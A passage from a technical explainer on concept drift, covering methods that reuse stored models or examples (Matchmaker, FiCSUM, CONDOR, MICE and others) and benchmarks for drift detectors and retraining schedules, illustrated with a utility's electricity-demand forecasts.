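Majidi and colleagues also compared SimReuse with retraining only after a drift alarm. Reuse cost about 12% less on average but took longer on three of the five series. The amounts were tiny. Regular retraining, including the search, cost about 1.6 cents a year on average. The saving could matter for a model that takes days to train, if reuse turns out to be accurate enough.

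### Matching single predictions: Matchmaker

SimReuse uses one model for a whole segment. Mallick, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Matchmaker*, instead choose a model for each prediction. Matchmaker stores one model for each recent batch of data and ranks the batches in two ways:

- **Nearness:** The decision trees in a random forest divide the inputs into small regions. A batch ranks higher if more of its observations share a region with the new input.
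- **Fit to recent outcomes:** The newest batch with known outcomes comes first. The others follow in order of how well their models predict that batch.

Each batch then gets one point for every batch below it in each ranking, and Matchmaker uses the model with the most points.

Suppose the town has three weekly batches. Batch A is from before the heat pumps and has many hours near 5°C, B is mild, and C is the newest and includes some cold hours. For a new hour at 5°C, the nearness ranking is A, C, B, which gives A two points and C one. The ranking by recent outcomes is C, B, A, which gives C two points and B one. C has the highest total, with three points to A's two, so Matchmaker uses C's model instead of the one from before the heat pumps.

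This protection can fail if the newest batch, C, has no cold hours. The nearness ranking then becomes A, B, C. The models from A and B are about equally good on C's mild hours, so A could easily come second in the other ranking. A would then have three points to C's two, and Matchmaker would choose A's outdated model.

Mallick and colleagues tested Matchmaker on two systems in Microsoft's cloud service. In the system that sends network incidents to the right team, it reduced operating costs by 18% compared with the existing model. In the system that predicts how heavily virtual machines will use their processors, it saved only 1%, and Microsoft kept its existing method. On the incident data, ranking by nearness alone gave an accuracy of 0.890, compared with 0.892 for both rankings together. The uncertainty was about 0.012, so the difference is little evidence that the second ranking helped.

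Matchmaker kept only seven batches in the main tests. With weekly batches, its memory covers less than two months, so it couldn't bring back last winter's model. Varying the number of batches from 3 to 15 made almost no difference to accuracy on the incident data. Like SimReuse, Matchmaker always chooses a model, even if no stored batch is close. The researchers accept that accuracy will fall when a completely new distribution first appears.

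### Matching by a statistical test: RCD

RCD, a framework for recurring concept drift, stores each classifier with a sample of its training data. After a drift alarm, it tests whether the new data could come from the same distribution as a stored sample. *Speeding Up Statistical Tests to Detect Recurring Concept Drifts* (Gonçalves Júnior and Barros, 2013) describes the tests as multivariate and non-parametric, meaning they compare several variables together and don't assume a particular shape of distribution.

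One example is a nearest-neighbour test, which pools two samples of equal size and counts how often an observation's closest neighbours come from its own sample. If the distributions are the same, this happens about half the time. A much higher share suggests that they differ. If the new data differ significantly from every stored sample, RCD can train a new classifier instead of reusing a stored one.

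However, the result depends on the sample size, as it does in drift detection. With small samples, the test may accept a poor match, and with very large ones it may reject a good match because of a trivial difference. The utility should therefore also set a maximum distance.

### When a perfect match selects the wrong model

Suppose this spring's temperatures are the same as last spring's, but the heat pumps were installed in between. The utility also has a model from last November, when it was 3°C colder but the heat pumps were already in place.

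The distance between last spring's temperatures and the current ones is zero, so a method that matches temperatures will choose last spring's model. That model's forecasts will be 4 MW too low on average in cold hours. November's model would predict those hours correctly, but a distance limit of 2°C would exclude it.

Matching on outcomes would help in this case. If 30% of spring hours are cold, the demand histogram is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 MW away from last spring's. But different relationships between inputs and demand can produce the same outcomes. When the town's factory moved its shift from day to night, the demand histogram stayed the same, but a stored model trained on the day shift would be wrong by 6 MW every hour.

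Outcome matching can also match a summer month with a winter one. In the first version of SimReuse, Majidi and colleagues report matches between August and January in the Zurich data. Suppose a town spends half the hours of a winter month at 5°C with a demand of 60 MW and half at 15°C with 40 MW. In a summer month, it spends half at 34°C with 60 MW and half at 20°C with 40 MW. The two months have identical demand histograms, but a decision tree trained on the winter month would predict 40 MW for everything above 15°C, which is 20 MW too low at 34°C.

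Comparing *pairs* of temperature and demand would reveal the difference in each of these cases except the factory's, which also requires the time of day. But the utility would have to wait for demand to be recorded, and for enough cold hours to see the effect of the heat pumps. If the first two weeks were warm, the pairs would look the same as last year's.

A stored model can also work well on data that differs greatly from its training data. A forecaster that has learned the full temperature curve from several years of data may work well in January, even though January's histogram looks nothing like that of its training data. Selecting the model with the closest training histogram could replace this forecaster with a less accurate one trained on a single month.

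### Setting the limit and choosing what to store

The limit has to allow for ordinary variation between years. As before, suppose the difference between two Aprils' average temperatures has a standard deviation of 2.1°C. If the limit is 0.5°C, the previous April will qualify less than 20% of the time, because the Wasserstein distance is at least as large as the difference between the averages. A limit of 4°C would accept most Aprils, but also many Marches and Mays.

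Storing more years makes a close match in temperature more likely. With ten past Aprils, there is about an 80% chance that at least one has an average within 0.5°C of this year's. But the closest could be the oldest, from long before the heat pumps, so storing more years doesn't make it more likely that the matched model is still right.

Majidi and colleagues estimate that storing 24 models of 12 MB each would cost less than 10 cents a year. The first version of SimReuse deleted models after three years, which would remove some outdated ones. But an age limit is crude, since it would keep a two-year-old model from before the heat pumps and delete a four-year-old one that handled a rare heatwave well.

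The utility could store the data as well as the model. *A Scalable Approach to Covariate and Concept Drift Management* (2024) describes a method that selects relevant batches of past data and trains on them. After the heat pumps arrived, the utility could train on last spring's mild and hot hours, which are still valid, and on cold hours recorded since. It would need recent outcomes to know which old hours to leave out.

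## Choosing stored knowledge by how well it predicts

The utility can test directly which stored models still work by running each one on the latest hours with known demand and preferring those with small errors. In the spring after the heat pumps arrive, this favours November's model over last spring's, even though last spring's temperatures are the closer match. Nine well-separated cold hours would be enough to tell the two models apart.

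### Describing a concept by its inputs and errors

FiCSUM, a method from 2021, combines this test with a comparison of the data. It describes each concept by a long list of numbers called a fingerprint. To build the fingerprint, it computes 13 kinds of measure, such as the average, the spread and the correlation between successive values, for each input, the true labels, the classifier's predictions, its errors and the gaps between errors.

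After a drift alarm, every stored classifier labels the latest 75 observations. The program calculates the resulting fingerprint for each classifier and compares it with the one stored for that classifier. A classifier qualifies if the similarity is within two standard deviations of its usual level. The program reuses the qualifying classifier with the highest similarity, or starts a new one if none qualifies. Some of the 75 observations may come from before the change, so the program repeats the selection 75 observations later.

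The measures have different units, and some say little about which concept is in force. FiCSUM therefore gives each one the weight

w = (1/σ) × d,

where σ is the measure's usual variation within a concept and d describes how well it separates concepts. The program learns both from the stream. Suppose last spring's model, tested on this spring's hours, misses by more than 3.3 MW in 26% of them instead of the usual 10%. In windows of 75 independent hours, an error rate of 10% varies by about 3.5 points, so this rise is more than four times the usual variation. A 2°C difference in average temperature would count for much less if that average normally varies by 4°C.

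The researchers tested FiCSUM on 11 datasets, six real and five artificial, in which each concept appeared nine times. They compared it with versions that used only the error rate, only measures of the inputs, or only measures of labels and errors. FiCSUM had the highest or joint-highest *kappa*, which is accuracy corrected for chance agreement, on six datasets. Its main advantage was that it never failed badly, whereas the inputs-only version had a kappa of 0.41, against FiCSUM's 0.97, on the artificial STAGGER stream, where only the labelling rule changes.

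Recognising a concept didn't always improve the predictions. On wine data, FiCSUM's stored concepts matched the true ones with an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.54 for the error rate alone, but kappa rose only from 0.20 to 0.23. In a comparison with other methods on nine of the datasets, an adaptive random forest, which stores no old concepts, had or tied for the highest kappa on seven. FiCSUM took between 1.3 and 5.4 times as long to run. An operator who only wants accurate predictions may therefore not need to know which concept has returned.

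### Weighting models by their losses

Other methods judge stored models by their predictions alone, and Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues describe several. Learn++.NSE trains one model on each batch of data, leaves it unchanged, and gives it more influence when its recent accuracy is high. CPF treats two classifiers that behave alike over a stretch of data as the same concept, which keeps duplicates out of the store. CPF did very well on artificial streams with clear repetition, but on real data it didn't beat RCD, which matches samples of the data.

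Zhao, Cai and Zhou (2018), in *Handling Concept Drift via Model Reuse*, proposed CONDOR, which combines the predictions of all stored models in a weighted average. After each outcome, it updates every model's weight:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss).

The constant η sets how quickly poor models lose influence. Suppose η = 1 and two models start with equal weights but have losses of 0.1 and 0.4 per prediction. After ten predictions, the better model has e³ ≈ 20 times the weight of the other, or 95% of the total. CONDOR also uses the weighted combination as a starting point for training its next model. It trains a new model after each drift alarm, or after a set period without an alarm, and then resets all the weights to equal values.

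That restart matters because accumulated losses are slow to reverse. Suppose the winter model did worse than the summer model by 0.3 per batch over ten summer batches. If the losses kept accumulating, the winter model would have to do better by 0.3 per batch for ten winter batches to catch up. But CONDOR's restart also temporarily gives every unsuitable model the same weight as the suitable ones.

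### Predicting from stored examples

*Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MICE, which evaluates its candidates only on the last labelled batch. MICE stores sets of labelled examples instead of trained models, and a single *tabular foundation model* makes predictions from whichever set it receives. This model is a neural network trained on many artificial tables to infer the outcome for a new row from labelled rows. Its parameters stay fixed, so changing the examples is the only way to adapt it.

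The simplest policy is to give the model the most recent rows, but a larger set takes longer to clear of old data after a drift. In *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026) tested the model TabICL on an artificial stream. After the first drift, it regained 90% of its earlier accuracy in about 60 observations with 50 rows and about 600 with 1,000 rows. With either size, rows from an old concept eventually drop out, and the model has to relearn that concept if it returns.

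MICE works with batches of 100 rows, whose labels arrive one batch late. For hourly data, a batch would last about four days. After each batch of labels, it does the following:

1. **Cut the stream.** Look for a rise in the error rate of predictions based on the last 300 rows. If there is one, end the current segment where the rise began. Otherwise, end it after 500 rows. Store only segments with at least 300 rows.
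2. **Merge similar segments.** Add the new segment to an existing set if that set predicts it almost as well as its own rows do. Otherwise, start a new set.
3. **Weight the sets.** Give the most influence to the sets that predicted the last labelled batch best.
4. **Limit the damage.** Mix the result with a prediction based only on the latest 1,000 rows.

In the first step, the test compares up to three recent batches with up to five earlier ones. For n₁ earlier and n₂ recent rows, the error rate has to rise by more than

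√( ½ (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ln 1,000 ).

With 500 earlier rows, the threshold is 20 percentage points for one recent batch and 14 points for three. The test would detect the effect of the heat pumps in a cold spell, when the share of forecasts that are off by more than 3.3 MW jumps from 10% to 64%. It would probably miss a change that raises the error rate by only 5 points.

The merging step measures what Wu and colleagues call *recall regret*, the extra error from using a stored set instead of the segment's own rows. If the error rate on the segment is 12% with the stored set and 11% with the segment's own rows, the regret is 1 point. This is within the 2-point limit, so MICE merges the segment with the stored set. When MICE uses the segment's own rows, it predicts each half from the other half so that the model can't look up the answers. In 144 pairs of artificial segments, this measure perfectly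 separated pairs with matching concepts from pairs with different ones. MICE keeps the latest 1,000 rows of each set and at most 12 sets, and drops the least recently used set when it runs out of space.

To set the weights, MICE calculates each set's *log-loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. A set with log-loss ℓ has a weight proportional to exp(−10ℓ). The candidates also include the latest 100, 300 and 1,000 rows, which are weighted in the same way as the stored sets. If three candidates have log-losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, their weights are 95%, 5% and 1%. When the best two differ by 0.01, their weights relative to each other are 52% and 48%, so the prediction is close to a plain average.

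### Limiting the harm of following memory

A single batch is a small sample. If a set is right 90% of the time, its accuracy on 100 independent rows has a standard error of 3 points, so a slightly worse set will often rank first by luck. MICE therefore mixes in a prediction from the latest 1,000 rows. It sets the proportions based on each prediction's past losses, counting each batch 10% less than the one after it. The loss is half the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a certain and correct prediction to 1 for a certain and wrong one.

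Wu and colleagues prove that, on any stream, MICE's discounted total loss exceeds that of the 1,000-row window by at most 2 ln 2, or 1.39. The discounted weights add up to about 10 batches, so the average excess is at most about 0.14 per batch. This limit is loose, since with two classes an excess of 0.14 is nearly the difference in loss between giving the correct answer a probability of 90% and giving it 60%. On 33 development streams, the largest total excess the researchers found was only 0.15.

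Using log-loss in this last step lowered accuracy on one artificial stream from 86.4% to 74.9%. Log-loss has no upper limit, so one batch of confident mistakes after a change outweighed the ten batches that followed.

### What recall is worth

Bringing back old examples helps only until the model could have learned the same thing from new ones. Suppose a concept returns for J batches, the stored set has accuracy A, and a model relearning from scratch has accuracy a_j in batch j. Wu and colleagues show that the average gain from recall is

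(1/J) Σ max(0, A − a_j) + (difference in the first batch)/J,

where the sum runs over batches 2 to J. The formula assumes that the stored set comes from a single concept, that the relearning model resets exactly when the concept changes, and that the weights clearly favour the better option after the first batch.

Suppose the town's utility predicts whether demand will exceed a limit, and a winter spell lasts five batches, or about three weeks. The stored winter examples give an accuracy of 90%. The table compares them with a concept that takes a long time to relearn and one that the model relearns almost completely from one batch:

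| Batch | Stored examples | Slow relearning | Gain in points | Fast relearning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 60% | 30 | 89% | 1 |
| 3 | 90% | 70% | 20 | 90% | 0 |
| 4 | 90% | 78% | 12 | 90% | 0 |
| 5 | 90% | 84% | 6 | 90% | 0 |

Leaving aside the first batch, the gains for the slow concept add up to 68 points, an average of 13.6 over the five batches. For the fast concept, the average is 0.2. The average also depends on how long the concept lasts. If winter lasts 20 batches and relearning catches up by the sixth, the same 68 points average 3.4 per batch.

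The utility can estimate the gain before building a store. It would take labelled hours from last winter, hold some out, and predict those using 50, 100, 200 and more of the others. If accuracy levels off at 100 hours, there is little reason to keep the rest. The utility can't tell from this test whether last winter's relation between temperature and demand will still hold this winter.

Wu and colleagues checked the formula on artificial streams whose concepts ranged from easy (about 50 rows to learn) to hard (more than 1,000). When the program was given the start of each concept, the measured gains (again without the first batch) were within 0.7 points of the predictions. For the full method on new streams, the formula ranked the gains better than it estimated their size, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across six combinations of difficulty and spell length. On standard artificial streams,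 which the model relearned from about 200 rows, the formula predicted a gain of at most 0.4 points over a reset, and the observed gain was 0.1.

### Results on controlled and real streams

The main controlled test used 24 artificial streams with ten inputs and four classes. Three concepts took turns in blocks of 500 or 2,000 rows, and each appeared three times. Only the relation between inputs and classes changed, so a method that matched input histograms could not have told the concepts apart. The real streams covered 29 stretches of data from 13 sources, including electricity prices, weather, insect sensors and spam. Nine further segments, on ransomware payments and network attacks, played no part in developing the method. The table gives average accuracies, all with the same tabular model:

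| Method | Controlled streams | Real streams | Nine further segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | 86.4% | 83.8% | 98.59% |
| Reset after a DDM alarm | 84.1% | 81.5% | 98.49% |
| Latest 1,000 rows | 61.9% | 83.3% | 98.57% |
| Mix of three recent windows | 81.6% | 83.0% | 98.44% |

On the controlled streams, most of the improvement over the 1,000-row window came from dropping outdated rows quickly. A reset alone added 22 points, and MICE added another 2.3 on average. The benefit of recall varied widely and was greatest for hard concepts in short blocks. In one set of 12 streams, the gain over a reset reached 8.5 points for the hardest combination.

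On balance, resetting reduced accuracy on the real streams. At worst, it was 9.6 points less accurate than the 1,000-row window. MICE was never more than 0.23 points less accurate than the window, and it was more accurate on 24 of the 29 streams. The mixing step accounts for much of MICE's ability to avoid large losses. In a version with fixed 500-row segments, the worst shortfall was 0.25 points with mixing and 2.3 points without it.

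The average gain of half a point is modest, and the researchers had used many of these streams to develop the method. On the nine further segments, the gain over the 1,000-row window was only 0.02 points. The researchers had predicted that MICE would be the most accurate method using the tabular model on at least six of the nine, but it came first on four.

A longer window that kept the latest 3,000 rows was more accurate than MICE with fixed segments on 21 of the 29 real streams, and it took 0.42 seconds per batch compared with 1.07. MICE was still 0.31 points more accurate on average, because it won by 3.3 to 5.5 points on four insect streams and by 6.9 on Rialto, a series of webcam images with a daily cycle. These figures imply that the window was roughly 0.6 points better, on average, on the other 24 streams. A utility should therefore try a longer window first, and add a store of old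 concepts only if its own data contain sharp changes that repeat.

Verma and colleagues also found that the amount of memory mattered more than the rule for choosing which rows to keep. On 50 years of daily weather data, increasing the memory from 100 to 1,000 rows raised TabICL's accuracy from 78.8% to 81.8%. Choosing rows to avoid redundancy, instead of keeping the newest, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points at any memory size. But neither selection rule they tested grouped rows by concept, so their results don't show whether recalling a whole concept would help.

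Merging mainly saves computation. Wu and colleagues compared MICE with an archive that kept every segment as a separate set. With fixed segments that lined up with the changes, MICE was 0.3 points more accurate and used 8.4 candidates per batch, compared with the archive's 14.2. When they limited the archive to the same computing time as MICE, it fell 6.7 points behind.

### When a stored set mixes two concepts

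A stored set is much less useful if it contains rows from both before and after a change. In one experiment, MICE used fixed segments of 500 rows on eight artificial streams. When the segments lined up with the changes, it was 3.09 points more accurate than a reset. Moving every change 200 rows into a segment turned this gain into a loss of 3.67 points. Realigning the segments restored a gain of 3.01 points, so the misalignment had caused the loss.

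After the move, a segment containing a change held 200 rows of the old concept and 300 of the new. In the researchers' idealised analysis, such a set should still work perfectly, because the new concept has the majority at every input. But real sets have only a few rows near any given input. If a prediction took the majority of three nearby rows, each with a 60% chance of coming from the new concept, it would follow the new concept only 65% of the time. Similarly, if 40% of the cold hours in the town's set are from before the heat pumps, the average is 62.4 MW, which is 1.6 MW too low for the present and 2.4 MW too high for the past.

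Cutting at detected changes solved most of the problem. On 72 new streams with changes at random positions, MICE beat a reset on 70, by 2.85 points on average, compared with only about 0.7 points with fixed segments. The detector found 570 of the 576 changes, each within one batch of when it first appeared. But in 12% of the segments, more than 5% of the rows came from another concept, mostly on streams with short blocks. The changes in these streams were large and abrupt, whereas a slow drift would leave no clean place to cut.

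In *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) explain why even slight mixing can matter over time. They study a program that tracks an average that jumps between a few recurring levels. If the program starts afresh after each of S changes, its total error over T observations grows like √(ST). If it could pool all past data from the current level, the error would grow like √(MT), where M is the number of levels. With 100 changes among four levels, this pooling would cut the error to about a fifth.

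Pooling reduces noise, but misplaced observations still bias the estimate every time the program uses them. The researchers' method, ECR, therefore limits how often it reuses each block of data. Each use adds 1/W to the block's running total, where W is the number of observations in the pooled average. ECR retires the block when its total reaches a limit. With a limit of 4 and averages over 100 observations, this happens after 400 uses, by which time newer blocks from the same level can replace it.

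In simulations with clean blocks, more reuse always reduced the error. With contaminated blocks, more reuse reduced the error at first and then increased it, and the best limit on reuse was lower when the contamination was worse. Gafni and colleagues also tested ECR on readings from an electronic nose exposed to three concentrations of a chemical, where it beat a version of CONDOR adapted to the task. They suggest that CONDOR weights its models equally after each restart, so models for the wrong concentration bias its estimates.

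Their theory also requires that the number of changes not grow much faster than √T for the full benefit of reuse, because the program needs some observations to notice each change. For a year of hourly readings, √T is about 94, or roughly one change every four days if constants are ignored. If changes come much more often than that, the loss from detecting them outweighs the benefit of reusing old data.

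### The first batch and late outcomes

When a concept returns suddenly, a method that relies on outcomes has no evidence for it yet. MICE predicts the first winter batch with weights from the last autumn batch, so the stored winter set may have almost no influence. The 13.6-point gain in the example excludes this first batch, which is a fifth of a five-batch spell and could in principle change the average by up to 20 points in either direction. Temperatures are available immediately and could help choose a stored set for the first few days, but they wouldn't show whether the heat pumps had made that set obsolete.

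Wu and colleagues always delivered labels one batch late. If the utility had to wait a month for meter readings, about seven batches of 100 hours would pass before the first winter outcomes arrived, and a three-week cold spell would be over before the stored set could gain any weight. Verma and colleagues tested a delay of 1,000 rows on four streams, though not with MICE. On one stream, where the task was to identify a household from a day's smart-meter readings, the delay cut TabICL's accuracy with the newest available rows from 90.6% to 59.7%. Keeping a more varied selection of old rows raised it to 63.8%, but made almost no difference on the other three streams.

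As with Matchmaker, getting outcomes promptly doesn't help if the last batch contains only mild hours. The models from before and after the heat pumps then receive equal weights, and when the next batch is cold, the combined forecast is 62 MW instead of 64. The utility could avoid this by comparing the models on the most recent cold hours, even if those are several weeks old.

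## Checking whether a drift detector is worth having

To decide whether a drift detector is worth having, the utility has to check whether the detector finds real changes and whether acting on its alarms improves the forecasts. The answers can differ, because a real change may not hurt the forecasts and a false alarm may lead to useful retraining.

### Scoring alarms on a stream

Scoring a detector requires a list of true changes and a rule for matching alarms to them. Most rules count an alarm as correct if it comes within an *acceptable period* after a change. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues start this period when the change begins and end it a fixed number of observations after the change is complete, so alarms during a gradual transition also count.

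Suppose the town has three abrupt changes in a year, at hours 2,000, 5,000 and 7,000, and the utility accepts alarms up to two weeks (336 hours) late. A detector raises alarms at hours 900, 2,100, 2,250, 5,600 and 7,050.

- *Recall* is the share of changes that the detector found. Here it is two out of three, or 67%.
- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct. Three of the five alarms came in time, so it is 60%.
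- The *false-alarm rate* is the number of false alarms per unit of time, here two a year.
- *Detection delay* is the average time from a change to the first correct alarm, here (100 + 50)/2 = 75 hours.

The alarm at hour 5,600 counts as false because it came 600 hours after the change. If the utility accepted delays of up to four weeks, recall would rise to 100% and precision to 80%, but the average delay would rise to 250 hours. The utility should therefore set the maximum acceptable delay before the test, based on how long it can tolerate poor forecasts.

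The alarm at hour 2,250 repeats an earlier one. Cerqueira and colleagues count it as another correct alarm, though they also define a version of recall that counts each change only once. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) counts repeated alarms as neither correct nor false, which would lower precision here to two out of four.

Detection delay can be misleading on its own because it leaves out missed changes, so a detector that finds only the most obvious changes will look fast. "False-alarm rate" also has several meanings. It can mean the number of false alarms per unit of time, but Iovine and colleagues use it for the share of alarms that are false, after removing repeats. If a detector's only alarm in ten years is false, its rate is 0.1 a year by the first definition and 100% by the second.

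### Fourteen detectors on seven datasets

Cerqueira and colleagues inserted known changes into seven real datasets, including electricity prices, weather and gas-sensor readings. In each trial, they shuffled the observations, picked a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through, and altered the data after it in one of four ways:

- **Feature permutation** rearranges the input columns, so that temperatures might appear where wind speeds used to be.
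- **Feature filtering** drops every observation in which one chosen input is above its earlier median.
- **Class prior drift** drops some observations from one class, which makes that class rarer.
- **Label swap** gives one class the label of another.

They ran 50 trials for each combination of dataset and change, with both abrupt and gradual versions. The acceptable period ended 500 to 2,500 observations after the change, depending on the dataset. Most of the 14 detectors monitored the errors of a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. The table shows average F1 scores for selected detectors after abrupt changes, with the average rank among the 14 in brackets:

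| Detector | Feature permutation | Feature filtering | Class prior | Label swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.61 (2.7) | 0.24 (4.4) | 0.30 (3.9) | 0.37 (1.1) |
| STEPD | 0.53 (3.7) | 0.26 (3.4) | 0.28 (4.3) | 0.33 (2.4) |
| ADWIN | 0.27 (7.6) | 0.24 (4.1) | 0.31 (4.1) | 0.16 (7.1) |
| DDM | 0.02 (11.4) | 0.16 (7.3) | 0.19 (6.0) | 0.09 (9.9) |
| GMA | 0.13 (7.7) | 0.10 (9.0) | 0.12 (8.7) | 0.15 (7.3) |
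| ABCD(X) | 0.98 (1.0) | 0.02 (12.7) | 0.00 (13.1) | 0.00 (13.1) |

SEED, which compares short-term with long-term error statistics, and STEPD were the most consistent. But a high rank only means that a detector did better than the others, and even these two had low F1 scores for three of the four changes. STEPD, for example, ranked first on abrupt feature filtering with an F1 score of 0.26.

A timer that raises an alarm every 500 observations, regardless of the data, shows how low these scores are. It would have a recall of 100%, because every acceptable period is at least 500 observations long. The acceptable period covers an average of 5.5% of each stream, so about 5.5% of the timer's alarms would be correct, and its F1 score would be about 0.10. On abrupt label swaps, CUSUM, DDM, EWMA, Page–Hinkley and RDDM had the true labels but still scored between 0.03 and 0.10, no better than the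 timer. GMA, which uses a moving average of the errors, found 97–100% of the changes, but only 5–8% of its alarms were correct, which is also close to what the timer would achieve.

ABCD(X) uses only the inputs. It ranked first on abrupt feature permutation and, as expected, almost last on label swaps, which leave the inputs unchanged. The researchers conclude that input-only detectors do better on changes in the inputs than on changes in the labels. However, ABCD(X) ranked 12.7 on feature filtering, which also changes the inputs, and found only 1% of the changes. Filtering removes the upper half of one input's values, a change large enough to show immediately in a histogram of that input. But ABCD(X) monitors how well a model can compress and reconstruct the inputs. It probably missed the change because the remaining observations resembled ones the model had already learned to reconstruct.

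No detector scored above 0.26 on abrupt feature filtering. This may be partly because filtering leaves the relation between inputs and labels the same for the remaining observations, so the tree's error rate may hardly rise. The benchmark counts a harmless change as missed if the detector raises no alarm, although an operator interested only in accuracy might not want one.

The results also depend on the model that the detector monitors. Cerqueira and colleagues tested five models on the electricity data with label swaps and found that the ranking of the detectors was largely the same. But no detector was the best for all five, and Page–Hinkley scored 0.02 with the Hoeffding tree and 0.78 with OzaBoost, which combines several models. On an artificial stream, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM's false alarms were about 238,000 observations apart when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier,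 which treats the inputs as independent within each class, and 1,400 apart when it monitored a Hoeffding tree.

To reduce this effect, Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 datasets with a simple classifier that predicts the most common recent label in each region of the inputs. ADWIN found the largest share of changes but was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised fewer false alarms but took longer to detect changes. No detector was best on every measure. Using the same classifier for every detector makes them easier to compare, but the utility still needs to test a detector with its own forecaster.

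The shuffling in the 2026 benchmark ensures that the inserted change is the only one, but it also removes seasons, warm spells and every other dependence on time. The results are therefore weak evidence about a seasonal series such as the town's demand. The benchmark also had only one change per trial and assumed labels arrived immediately.

### What accuracy can and can't show

Many studies judge a detector by the accuracy of a model that resets after each alarm. Khan and Sadaoui, for instance, compare 15 methods by how well the resulting classifiers separate the classes, even on artificial streams where they know when the changes occurred. In *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), Albert Bifet argues against this practice and shows that a "non-change detector", which doesn't detect change, can also improve accuracy.

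This can happen when successive labels tend to be the same. Suppose the town's demand is above 50 MW for ten hours in a row each day and below it for the other 14. A program that repeats the previous hour's label is wrong twice a day, so it is 92% accurate without using the temperature. Frequent resets have a similar effect because they make a model rely on the latest labels. In *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, Žliobaitė (2013) warned that high accuracy on Electricity, which more than 40 drift experiments had already used, doesn't necessarily mean that a method adapts well.

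Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl tested this on 11 real streams in *The Window Dilemma*. They combined four detectors with naive Bayes and Hoeffding trees, and reset the model after each alarm. For comparison, they reset the same models on a fixed schedule, usually every 60 observations. They also tested random forests that they never updated, retrained on the latest batch, or retrained on all past data. The table shows the accuracy of selected methods on six of the streams, in percent:

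| Method | Electricity | Forest cover | Insects, abrupt | Insects, incremental | Weather | Yoga |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | 84.8 | 91.4 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 68.1 | 48.7 |
| Naive Bayes, no resets | 76.3 | 56.6 | 53.6 | 46.5 | 69.6 | 54.3 |
| Naive Bayes with ADWIN | 82.3 | 71.4 | 63.2 | 52.6 | 70.7 | 55.1 |
| Naive Bayes, scheduled resets | 86.3 | 81.5 | 54.2 | 39.2 | 73.2 | 54.6 |
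| Forest, never updated | 62.6 | 67.3 | 55.8 | 19.3 | 72.8 | 60.0 |
| Forest, latest batch | 81.9 | 78.1 | 69.8 | 58.4 | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Forest, all past data | 78.2 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 55.0 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| Adaptive random forest | 88.3 | 89.4 | 71.4 | 58.7 | 78.1 | 68.8 |

On the Electricity dataset, repeating the last label was more accurate than naive Bayes with ADWIN, and scheduled resets were more accurate than either. On the forest-cover dataset, repeating the last label beat every other method in the study.

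Scheduled resets beat ADWIN on eight of the 11 streams with naive Bayes, but on only five with Hoeffding trees. They did much worse on the insect streams with either model, probably because 60 observations are too few to learn six classes. The comparison also slightly favoured the schedules, because the researchers used default settings for the detectors but chose some of the reset intervals to match a month or a season.

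The *adaptive random forest* uses drift detectors to replace individual trees, and it had the best median rank in the study. But it could learn from every observation, while the other forests waited 50 to 5,000 observations between updates. When the researchers updated it on the same schedule as the others, the forest retrained on all past data beat it on eight of 11 streams, and the one retrained on the latest batch beat it on seven. So its advantage seems to have come largely from frequent updates.

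The model still needed newer data on the insect stream with incremental changes, but it could get them through scheduled retraining as well as through a detector. The forest that was never updated scored 19.3%, compared with 58.4% for the one retrained on the latest batch. The never-updated forest had only 100 training observations, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, since a forest trained in the same way scored 55.8% on the insect stream with abrupt changes.

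The best choice of training data also varied by dataset. Forests trained on the latest batch did better on the insect streams, while those trained on all past data were 7 points better on the weather data and 16 on Yoga. A detector that discards everything before an alarm would have thrown away useful data on the last two.

*How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) examined how accuracy relates to detection when the true changes are known. The main experiment used 500 artificial streams, each with 500 batches of 200 observations, and a detector that raised alarms at random. Higher accuracy went with fewer missed changes but also, less strongly, with more false alarms.

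False alarms probably do more harm in practice than they did in this experiment. Each classifier learned from a single batch and then stayed fixed until the next alarm, so a false alarm only replaced one small model with another. Resetting a forecaster trained on several years of data would discard more. The relation between accuracy and detection also depended on the stream. On artificial streams from two common generators, Sine and AGRAWAL, the changes hardly affected accuracy, so accuracy was almost useless for judging detection.

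### Retraining by schedule or by alarm

*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) calls retraining at fixed intervals *periodic* and retraining after a drift alarm *informed*. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared the two under a limited budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The artificial streams had 10,000 observations and changed halfway through. Each new model took between 11 and 520 observations to come into use, and the old one made the predictions in the meantime. The table shows accuracy after the change, in percent, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings:

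| When the program retrained | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| When recent errors exceeded a limit | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| After an ADWIN alarm | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

Fixed intervals clearly did best after abrupt and gradual changes. For recurring changes, where the stream switched between two concepts every 1,000 observations, both alarm-based policies had slightly higher accuracy, but the difference could have been due to chance.

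The alarm-based policies did worse largely because they used the retraining budget badly. A schedule spreads retrainings evenly, so about half were always left for after the change. With the shortest waiting time and abrupt drift, the error limit triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none after it. With the longest waiting time, the error limit's accuracy rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the program couldn't start a new retraining while another was in progress and so still had some left when the data changed. ADWIN instead retrained too little, using only 30% of its budget under gradual drift.

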